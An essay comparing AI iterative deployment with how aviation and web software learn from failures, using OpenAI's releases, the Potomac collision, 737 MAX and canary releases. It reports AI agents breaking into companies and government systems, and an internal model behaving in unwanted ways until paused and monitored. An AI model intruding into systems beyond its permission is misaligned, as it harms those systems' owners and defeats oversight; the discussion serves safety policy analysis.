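# How fast aviation and software learn from failure, and whether AI development can do the same

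## The claim that AI can be made safe by releasing it and learning

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successively stronger AI models and correcting them based on what their use reveals. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has defended it in a series of public documents and traces it to 2019. The policy rests on a more general claim that people can release a technology before they fully understand it, provided its makers learn from failures quickly enough. Precedents include aviation, which became very safe largely by investigating its accidents, and web software, which became reliable through small, frequent releases that engineers can reverse within minutes. Whether AI can follow either depends on how long the learning takes and what goes wrong in the meantime.

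Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a strong version of this claim at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026. In the months before, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken into several companies and into government systems. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Altman described these intrusions as lessons and called contact with reality the only known way to make the technology safe. Another Chinese report of the event, IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*, says he called it one important way to understand the risks. Few people would dispute the milder version, but the stronger one implies that nothing can substitute for letting some failures happen.

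### The feedback loop and its terms

A feedback loop is the sequence from a failure to a tested correction in use. It has six steps, and a bakery that has just put a new loaf on sale can illustrate them all:

1. Notice: a customer phones to report a rash.
2. Stop: the baker takes the loaf off the shelves.
3. Explain: she traces the rash to sesame in a new supplier's flour.
4. Fix: she changes the supplier.
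5. Prove: a laboratory tests a trial batch and finds no sesame.
6. Release: every branch starts selling the corrected loaf.

Skipping a step can leave the fault in place. For example, a baker who changes the flour without finding the cause of the problem may still have sesame on her trays. Six more terms describe how well a loop works.

| Term | Meaning | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Loop time | The time from a failure to a tested correction in use everywhere it is needed | Twelve days pass between the first rash and the day the last branch sells the corrected loaf |
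| Detection delay | The time between a failure and the moment someone able to act on it knows of it | The customer waits four days before phoning |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not | An apprentice spots the seeds before anyone bakes with the flour |
| Rollback | A return to the previous version, which restores the system but not what the system has already done | The baker sells the old loaf again, but customers have already eaten the new one |
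| Exposure | The amount of use in which a failure could have shown itself | The bakery has sold 40 loaves, or 40,000 |
| Irreversible failure | A failure whose harm nobody can undo and which may leave no chance to apply the lesson | A customer dies and the bakery closes for good |

Exposure is the term people most easily forget. Suppose the sesame harms one buyer in 10,000. The chance that it has harmed anyone is about 0.4 percent after 40 sales to different people and about 98 percent after 40,000. A clean record after 40 sales is therefore almost no evidence that the loaf is safe. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model, with requests or agent runs in place of sales.

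### From GPT-2 to a policy

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

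In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their social effects and evaluate the impact after each stage. OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with partners in AI and security research.

OpenAI released the full model in November, after nine months, and reported what it had learned from the staged release. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but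 conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

From June 2020 OpenAI also offered its models through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model running on the company's machines. After two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is good evidence for iterative deployment, because OpenAI learned from the models' use that some of its worry had been misdirected.

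*Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's 2023 statement, made the practice a general strategy for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It hoped that deploying weaker versions first would minimize the situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from deployment shifted.

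OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the practical reasoning two months later. OpenAI argued that laboratory work is limited because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It would therefore release new systems to a gradually growing group of people and improve them along the way. The company presented this as an addition to safety work before release. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended, and it expected that later models might need longer.

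By early 2025 OpenAI had an explicit theory of why releasing AI and learning from it should make it safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of progress. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives as a sudden leap, so today's systems are mainly a chance to practise caution. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now placed itself in the continuous world and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

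That argument depends on how closely one model resembles the next. Lessons from this year's model carry over to a similar successor, but if a new model can do things its predecessor could not attempt, experience with the predecessor may not reveal the failures that matter. OpenAI partly concedes this in its own document, where it describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He added that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from what came before.

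The 2026 documents keep the policy and add restraints to it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but not its only safety strategy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes an example. During limited internal use, staff noticed a model built for very long tasks behaving in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, trained the new model to do better, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on, and restored limited access.

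The example includes all six steps of the loop, but OpenAI gave no date for the first failure or for the pause, so an outsider cannot work out the loop time. It also counts as "deployment" only in a loose sense, because the users were the company's own staff. The failures were discovered before any public release, which is much more cautious than learning from the public.

Two OpenAI posts from November 2026 go further in that direction. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into stages, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence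 becomes relative to people. Such a limit has to be in place before the failure it is meant to prevent, so releasing models and correcting them afterward would not produce it in time.

### Brundage's objection

In its 2025 document, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of what it considered the mistake of expecting AI to advance in sudden leaps. It said it had treated a modest model with "outsized caution" because it was rehearsing for such a leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. According to Nolan, he said the release fully matched and foreshadowed the later philosophy of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for doing so, and that none of its caution had rested on a belief in sudden leaps.

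The 2019 documents support his account, although he co-wrote them and so is not a neutral witness. They discuss spam, fake news and how long others would need to reproduce the model, but they do not mention a leap to AGI.

He worried more about the burden of proof. He read the retelling as setting a rule that treats concerns as alarmist and lets a company keep shipping unless somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Under such a rule, the evidence against a release would often have to be a failure that has already happened. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, similarly told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them.

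When Altman discussed GPT-2 again in April 2026, he credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which concedes much of Brundage's account, but he still called the original fear "a misplaced worry". The lack of visible misuse suggests that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. But OpenAI learned this through the nine months of staged release, so it doesn't show that caution was a mistake in February 2019, before anyone had looked.

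### Less time to learn

The people who promise to learn as they go also expect the world to change very fast. In a 2025 document, OpenAI expected AGI's transformative impact to begin "within a few years" and said the later world would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman believes AI could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases, and he expects faster improvement from one model to the next. Dario Amodei, who co-authored the GPT-2 announcement and now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has forecast decades of progress in biology within five to ten years.

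If AI compresses decades of research into years, it will probably speed up AI research too. New models would then arrive sooner, but some steps in learning from a release would still have to wait for people to use the system, run into trouble and report it. In a 2023 statement, Altman said he expected powerful AI to speed up progress, but also that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was saying so more bluntly. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He added that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In the same month OpenAI said it could not assume safety work would keep pace, and promised to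 slow or stop where it could not safeguard a system. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that Altman said at the DealBook Summit it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

Amodei had reached a similar view by September. According to *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, he wrote that months of analysis had convinced him that AI development should slow down. So the leading advocates of fast progress do not claim that releasing AI and learning from its failures will make it safe however fast development goes.

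### Two models to copy

In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American industry, labour and government bodies formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. Under Higgins's proposal, every AI interface would have a button for reporting unsafe output to both the company and the shared body. He wants AI developers to adopt aviation's later practice of looking for warning signs in ordinary flights, without first spending decades learning mainly from crashes, as aviation did.

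The AI Incident Database, inspired by aviation's accident records, collects reports of harm from AI so that developers can avoid repeating one another's mistakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept in *From Incidents to Insights* that it has fallen short of that aim. Aviation's records come from specialist investigators, whereas the AI database depends mostly on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail to explain a failure.

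OpenAI borrows from both aviation and software. It cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as sources for layered defences, in which an accident can happen only if every layer fails. Its working method is closer to software practice. It gives a system to a limited group, monitors it, pauses or rolls back if problems appear, and then widens access. Altman's 2023 statement uses the term "continuous deployment", but not in its software engineering sense of automatically releasing each small change to users once it has passed its tests. A new frontier model is rarely a small change, which is the difficulty Trager raised.

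### Three conditions

For any given kind of failure, the claim that developers can release and learn holds only if three conditions are met together.

The loop from failure to correction has to finish before the next serious failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncorrected fault causes serious failures at random, once every 60 days on average, and that the loop takes 30 days. The chance of at least one more serious failure before the correction arrives is then 1 − e^(−30/60), or about 39 percent. If wider use or greater capability shortens the average to 30 days and the loop still takes 30 days, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

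Society and the institutions that must apply the lesson also have to survive each failure. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that this harm is acceptable in return for AI's benefits. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that he does not accept truly catastrophic risks, among them a serious loss of control over AI. The policy thus depends on predicting before release which harms would be acceptable and which catastrophic, and for some failures iteration may not be possible at all.

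Finally, someone has to be able to withdraw a bad version. OpenAI could pause its long-running model in 2026 because the model ran under its control and only a limited group inside the company was using it. OpenAI can't withdraw GPT-2 because it published the full model's weights (its trained parameters) in November 2019. Anyone who kept a copy can still run it, regardless of what OpenAI has learned since.

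## How aviation turns accidents into changes, and when it was too slow

The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, under rules that nearly every country has accepted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains these rules as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Aviation's feedback loop has the same six steps as the bakery's, but several organisations share the work and no single deadline covers all of it.

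### From the crash site to a binding order

The investigating country first notifies the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture. Each then appoints a representative and advisers, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a diagram from IATA, the airlines' trade association. So if a Boeing aircraft crashes in Indonesia, American investigators and Boeing engineers join the investigation. The people who can change the design usually know of the crash within hours, so the detection delay is close to zero. The delay can be much longer for the faults that lead up to a crash.

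Investigators then secure the wreckage and recover the flight recorders, which store measurements from the aircraft's systems and the sound in the cockpit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, used these recordings after an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter's voice recorder showed that the crew never heard the words "pass behind that", because somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds as the controller said them.

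Annex 13 also requires an investigator independent of the regulator. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes American safety rules and runs air traffic control. In the Potomac case, the NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review it regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. A regulator investigating itself might not have reported this, which is one reason some people want an independent board for AI failures. The regulator and the airline still take part, because they have much of the technical knowledge. The FAA, the Army and PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, were represented at the NTSB's hearing.

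The sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame (AIN, *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13*, 2023). People who fear punishment tend to say less, and blaming one pilot can end the search for causes too early. *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision* (Skores, 2026) reports a board member's view that the systems around individuals had set them up to fail. Lawsuits do address blame, and in one brought by a passenger's family over the collision, the US government admitted that the helicopter crew's decisions were a cause of the deaths. American law keeps the NTSB's report out of such suits, so investigators and courts can work on the same crash separately.

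Under Annex 13, the investigating country sends ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days and publishes the final report within 12 months if possible, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If it can't meet the 12-month deadline, it must publish an interim statement. The preliminary report gives the facts established so far, usually without a cause. Before publishing the final report, investigators send a confidential draft to the countries involved, which have 60 days to comment (AIN, 2023). The NTSB also holds a public meeting, where board members and staff discuss the draft together for the first time, according to its chairwoman (Homendy, 2026).

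Investigators can recommend changes at any point, even before the final report, but they cannot order them. If an aircraft design has a defect, the regulator can issue a binding airworthiness directive to everyone who operates that type. The directive may require an inspection, a new part or a changed procedure, and an aircraft cannot legally fly if its operator has not complied by the deadline. In an emergency, the regulator can issue one within days.

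Years can pass between a safety recommendation and an order to carry it out. In 2008 the NTSB urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing such a rule, then repealed the instruction in 2018. In November 2024 the FAA again declined to add to its existing requirements. The Potomac collision happened 12 weeks later. In a simulation of the accident, the NTSB found that alerts based on ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact. The jet's existing system gave its warning about 20 seconds before impact and didn't call out where the traffic was. At a hearing after the crash, an FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In.

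### Late and missing reports

Many countries miss the 12-month target. In its *Annual Safety Report 2025*, IATA counted 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 and found completed investigations for only 63 percent of them. That 63 percent includes reports that took two or three years, so at least 37 percent missed the target, and almost certainly more.

The share of accidents with a final report is probably rising. IATA had earlier counted final reports for 47 percent of 242 accidents between 2018 and the middle of 2023, according to FlightGlobal. By July 2025 the share was 57 percent of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023, according to *Driving Safety*, a paper submitted to ICAO by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, the associations of airlines, manufacturers and pilots. The periods differ, and some of the rise may come from late reports on older accidents.

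The associations blame a shortage of money, expertise and trained investigators. They also object that some investigating agencies report to a transport ministry, a justice ministry or the aviation regulator, which can create conflicts of interest. IATA has also suggested that accidents have become too rare for some countries to stay skilled at investigating them. The world had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025.

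### Learning from flights that landed safely

As crashes became rarer, the industry needed other evidence, such as near misses, but it was wasting much of it. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

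The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to collect such near misses. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, analyses the reports and warns whoever can act. The FAA pays for the system. To encourage reports, it usually waives the penalty for someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, unless the event was an accident or a crime.

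Airlines and the FAA run similar programmes, and all such programmes depend on trust. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in November 2026 that organisations would share information only if they felt safe from enforcement. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that he traced this lesson to the run of accidents in the 1990s. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which Higgins wants AI developers to copy, dates from the same period.

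Flight-data monitoring can detect problems without anyone reporting them. Airlines collect recorder data from ordinary flights and search it for warning signs, such as an approach flown too fast or an alert from the collision-avoidance system. In the United States, a contractor called MITRE removes the airlines' names and combines their data with other sources in a shared programme, ASIAS. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. But sharing is slow. PSA Airlines told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in the shared system.

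Whether a near miss is investigated also depends on how it is classified. Annex 13 requires an investigation of a "serious incident" but not of an ordinary one, and the line between them is vague. Siow (2025) points out that investigators in the same agency can classify the same event differently. If they choose the milder label, the agency may never investigate the event, and its lessons can be lost.

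### What the Potomac collision shows about timing

After the Potomac collision, the FAA stopped the dangerous traffic almost at once, the NTSB took a year to determine the cause, and the wider corrections took longer.

| Date | Days after the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 0 | The aircraft collide, and the FAA restricts the airspace immediately afterward |
| 11 March 2025 | 41 | The NTSB urgently recommends closing part of helicopter Route 4 when aircraft are using the conflicting runway |
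| 14 March 2025 | 44 | The FAA removes that part of the route from its charts |
| 30 July 2025 | 182 | The NTSB opens a three-day public hearing |
| 27 January 2026 | 363 | The board decides the probable cause and issues 50 new recommendations |
| 17 February 2026 | 384 | Planned publication date of the final report |
| 29 October 2026 | 638 | The FAA's own deadline for updating helicopter charts nationwide |

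Closing the route to helicopters made it much less dangerous to wait a year for a full explanation. The NTSB also did not need that explanation to show, within six weeks, that the route came too close to the runway approach. A helicopter over the east bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter drifted toward the runway or flew too high, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

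The same facts had been available for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls between February 2020 and October 2024, a separate count that happens to match. Controllers' reports and the public ASRS database contained more warnings.

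The first of these figures needs some caution, because a distance of one nautical mile is not necessarily a near miss. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may legally pass closer than radar rules allow, and the radar data do not show when pilots were doing so. Ranking airports by how often collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend would have drawn attention away from Washington's airport, which had 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The systems suppress those orders below 900 feet during descent, to avoid nuisance alarms, so they could not have recorded any at the height where these aircraft met.

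Other measures were better, but the organisations involved did not use them well. The FAA had radar data showing close encounters and helicopters above their altitude limits, but had not used it to track either problem. One FAA programme flagged for review 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The Army did not take part in the shared data programme. Many helicopter operators didn't know their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

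Controllers had recognized the danger in time. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a local working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the recommendation in later years, but members recalled getting little feedback from senior managers on why it wasn't adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying its chart rules used the term for places where aircraft move on the ground.

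I would therefore put the main failure after the noticing step.

People close to the danger had seen it but could not close the route themselves, and those who could did not act until 67 people had died.

### Evidence that the industry learned

Flying has nevertheless become much safer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) measured the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. Worldwide, that risk fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This is a 39-fold improvement, and the risk roughly halved every decade.

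A trend like this shows that flying became safer, but not why. Engines, weather radar, navigation, collision warnings and training all improved during the same decades, some because of accident investigations and some for other reasons. An average can also hide a serious failure, as it does in the safest period in the study, which includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Airbus's annual accident statistics sort jets into four generations, from early types such as the Comet to aircraft whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. This fits the idea that manufacturers apply lessons from old designs to new ones. But older jets often end up with poorer airlines and at less well-equipped airports, so design does not explain the whole difference.

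In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan followed American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to see whether individual airlines learned from their accidents and incidents. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. They argued that people search more deeply when causes vary, whereas after a run of similar events they tend to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Those with more varied operations seemed to learn more from other airlines and from general improvements in technology.

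In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined whether airlines learn from near misses as they do from accidents. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as how cautious they were, could not explain the results. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger.

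Neither study is an experiment. An airline that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year by chance alone, which can look like learning. Changes in how willingly staff report incidents can also distort the counts. Even so, the finding about near misses fits the Potomac evidence well. Thousands of close approaches had ended safely, and the NTSB found that a "make it work" attitude had become routine in the tower.

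### Three second crashes

In three well-known cases, the industry had a warning but did not fix the problem before it caused a second accident. The process of turning accidents into changes failed at a different step each time.

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets the next day. Much of the wreckage lay on the seabed, and investigators did not yet know the cause. Engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, with particular attention to fire, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, 16 days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

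This time the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate, and government engineers at Farnborough put a complete fuselage in a water tank. They repeatedly raised and released the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including about 1,200 real flights made before the test. Metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of an opening in the cabin. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

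De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the accidents, and its test section had survived some 18,000 cycles. But the result was misleading, because engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal at its weakest points. When the Comet returned to service in 1954, its makers had acted on a long list of guesses but could not show that any of them was right.

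**The DC-10, 1972 and 1974.** On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure below the cabin collapsed part of the floor, which damaged the controls that ran beneath it. The pilots landed in Detroit, and nobody died. It was a nearly ideal near miss to learn from, because the danger was obvious and investigators had the whole aircraft to examine.

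Investigators quickly found that ground staff could close the door so that it looked locked when it was not. Less than four weeks after the accident, the NTSB recommended a lock that would make this impossible and vents that would relieve the pressure on the floor. By then, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage, had written an internal memo predicting that doors would open again and that an aircraft would probably be lost.

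The FAA could have made the changes compulsory with an airworthiness directive. Instead, its administrator agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which asked airlines to modify the door through service bulletins. On 3 March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew open after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. The industry had known the cause for almost 21 months. The manufacturer's records showed a modification to the door as complete, but nobody had carried it out on that aircraft.

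**The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019.** Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling pilots how to respond to such a failure. The 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

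In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA assumed that the future fleet would have about 4,800 aircraft flying for some 45 years, and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the analysis a year later.

Fifteen accidents in 45 years is an average of one every three years, which would make the chance of another within 132 days about 11 percent. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service at the time, and roughly adjusting for the smaller fleet lowers that chance to around 1 percent. At that risk, waiting a few months for the software looked tolerable. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people.

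The second crash alone does not prove the estimate wrong, since an event with a 1 percent chance does sometimes happen. But the estimate depended heavily on the assumption about pilots, and the evidence for that assumption was poor. The Ethiopian crew had followed part of the published procedure and still could not recover the aircraft. China grounded the type the day after the crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months of work on the software, the wiring and pilot training.

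In each case, officials or companies let flights continue, relying on a fix they had not shown to be sufficient. They could have grounded the aircraft until they had better evidence, as they did after the second crash. How much evidence a developer would need to judge that a fix for a rare AI failure is sufficient is a statistical question, discussed later.

### What made the loop work

Aviation survived these failures and later became safer because of several features of the industry that have little to do with the quality of its investigators.

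Aircraft designs stay in service for decades. The first 737 carried passengers in 1968, and Boeing still builds newer versions of it. A lesson that takes two years to learn can therefore protect passengers for another 20 or 30 years. Much of what is learned from one type also applies to others, since they face the same weather, fly to the same airports and have pressurised cabins made of metals that fatigue. After the Paris crash, regulators required stronger floors or better venting on other wide-body jets as well as the DC-10.

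Popular designs also make millions of flights, which gives rare faults many chances to appear. The Comet had made far fewer when it began to fail. Even with millions of flights, fatal accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them alone. IATA recorded eight in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. At that rate, a design making a million flights a year would have a fatal accident roughly every five years. This is why the industry puts so much effort into studying near misses and routine flight data.

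The losses are also limited. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two jumbo jets on the island of Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. But the airlines, manufacturers and regulators were all still there to apply the lesson, and nearly everyone who might later benefit from it was still alive. A faulty design causes crashes one aircraft at a time, so after each crash the authorities have another chance to prevent the rest.

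Regulators can also ground the other aircraft of the same type, because every airliner has a registration, a known operator and a crew who need permission to take off. When they grounded the 737 MAX, the world's airlines parked nearly 400 aircraft within days and kept them on the ground until the authorities were satisfied, at a cost of billions of dollars.

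## How continuous deployment keeps software failures small, and when it does not

The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. A company that runs a website can withdraw a bad version within minutes, because the program runs on the company's own computers. Continuous deployment relies on this speed. Engineers release small changes automatically and accept that some will fail.

Engineers have to change software to repair it, but changes are also the main source of failures. At Google, they account for roughly 70 percent of outages, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Engineers therefore try to limit how much any single change can break.

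### One release from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a large online shop changes how the checkout calculates postage and releases that change on its own. If she had bundled it with 200 others and the checkout failed, her team would have to search all of them for the cause, and withdrawing the bundle would also remove the good changes. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, recommends small, self-contained changes because they are easier to reverse and because repairs reach users sooner.

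Automated tests then check the postage calculation by itself and the whole shop with simulated customers, and compare its speed with earlier measurements. A colleague also reads the code. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how two companies organised this work. Developers wrote and ran their own tests. A separate release team judged how risky each update was, partly from the record of the people who wrote it, and could send it back. Developers stayed on call after the release, so the first person to hear of a failure usually still remembered the code.

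Tests never reproduce real use exactly, and some are too dangerous to run. Simulated orders sent to a live billing system, for example, might charge real customers. After testing, teams therefore use a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of real users, perhaps 1 percent, and compares it with the old version over the same period. Google's engineers warn against replacing the whole system and comparing its performance before and after. Weekend customers behave differently from weekday ones, and that alone would make a version released on a Monday look different from the old one.

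If the canary does well, more users get the new version in stages. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, starts with a test stage, a canary and a pilot, then moves to a lightly used region and a busier one. It pairs the remaining regions and updates one region in each pair before the other. Software that releases hundreds of changes a day can still take most of a day to roll out each one. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a fifth of Azure's rollouts last over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

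Monitoring programs measure errors and delays at every stage. If the new version does clearly worse, they stop the release and start a rollback. Engineers can look for the cause of the fault afterward, while customers use a version that works. But the shop still has to refund anyone it overcharged for postage before the rollback.

Afterward the team writes a review called a postmortem. Google's postmortems, like accident investigations, do not assign blame. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from Google's account of its methods, says incidents that set off no alarm are especially valuable to review because they probably reveal a gap in the monitoring.

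### What ten minutes of a canary can reveal

Suppose the shop receives 10 million requests an hour and sends 1 percent of them to the new version. The old version fails on 0.1 percent of requests, and a fault in the new one doubles this to 0.2 percent.

| Time since release | Requests to the canary | Errors expected from the old version | Errors from the new version | Extra errors caused by the canary | Extra errors had everyone received it |
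|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,667 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 167 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 17 | 33 | 17 | 1,667 |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |

After one minute the team cannot tell whether anything is wrong, since a healthy version would produce three or more errors about a quarter of the time by chance. After ten minutes the evidence is strong, because a healthy version would produce 33 or more errors only about once in 4,000 trials. If the team stops the release then, the fault will have caused about 17 extra errors instead of about 1,700.

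The team will miss this if it looks only at the shop's total errors, which rise from 0.1 percent to 0.101 percent. Google's engineers use a more extreme example, in which a new version fails on 20 percent of requests but serves only 5 percent of traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. The team therefore has to count each version's errors separately.

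Canaries are much less likely to catch rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a million has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in the canary's first ten minutes. Once everybody has the new version, it occurs about ten times an hour. This is the problem of exposure again, because a larger or longer canary is more likely to reveal the fault only by letting it harm more people before it is caught.

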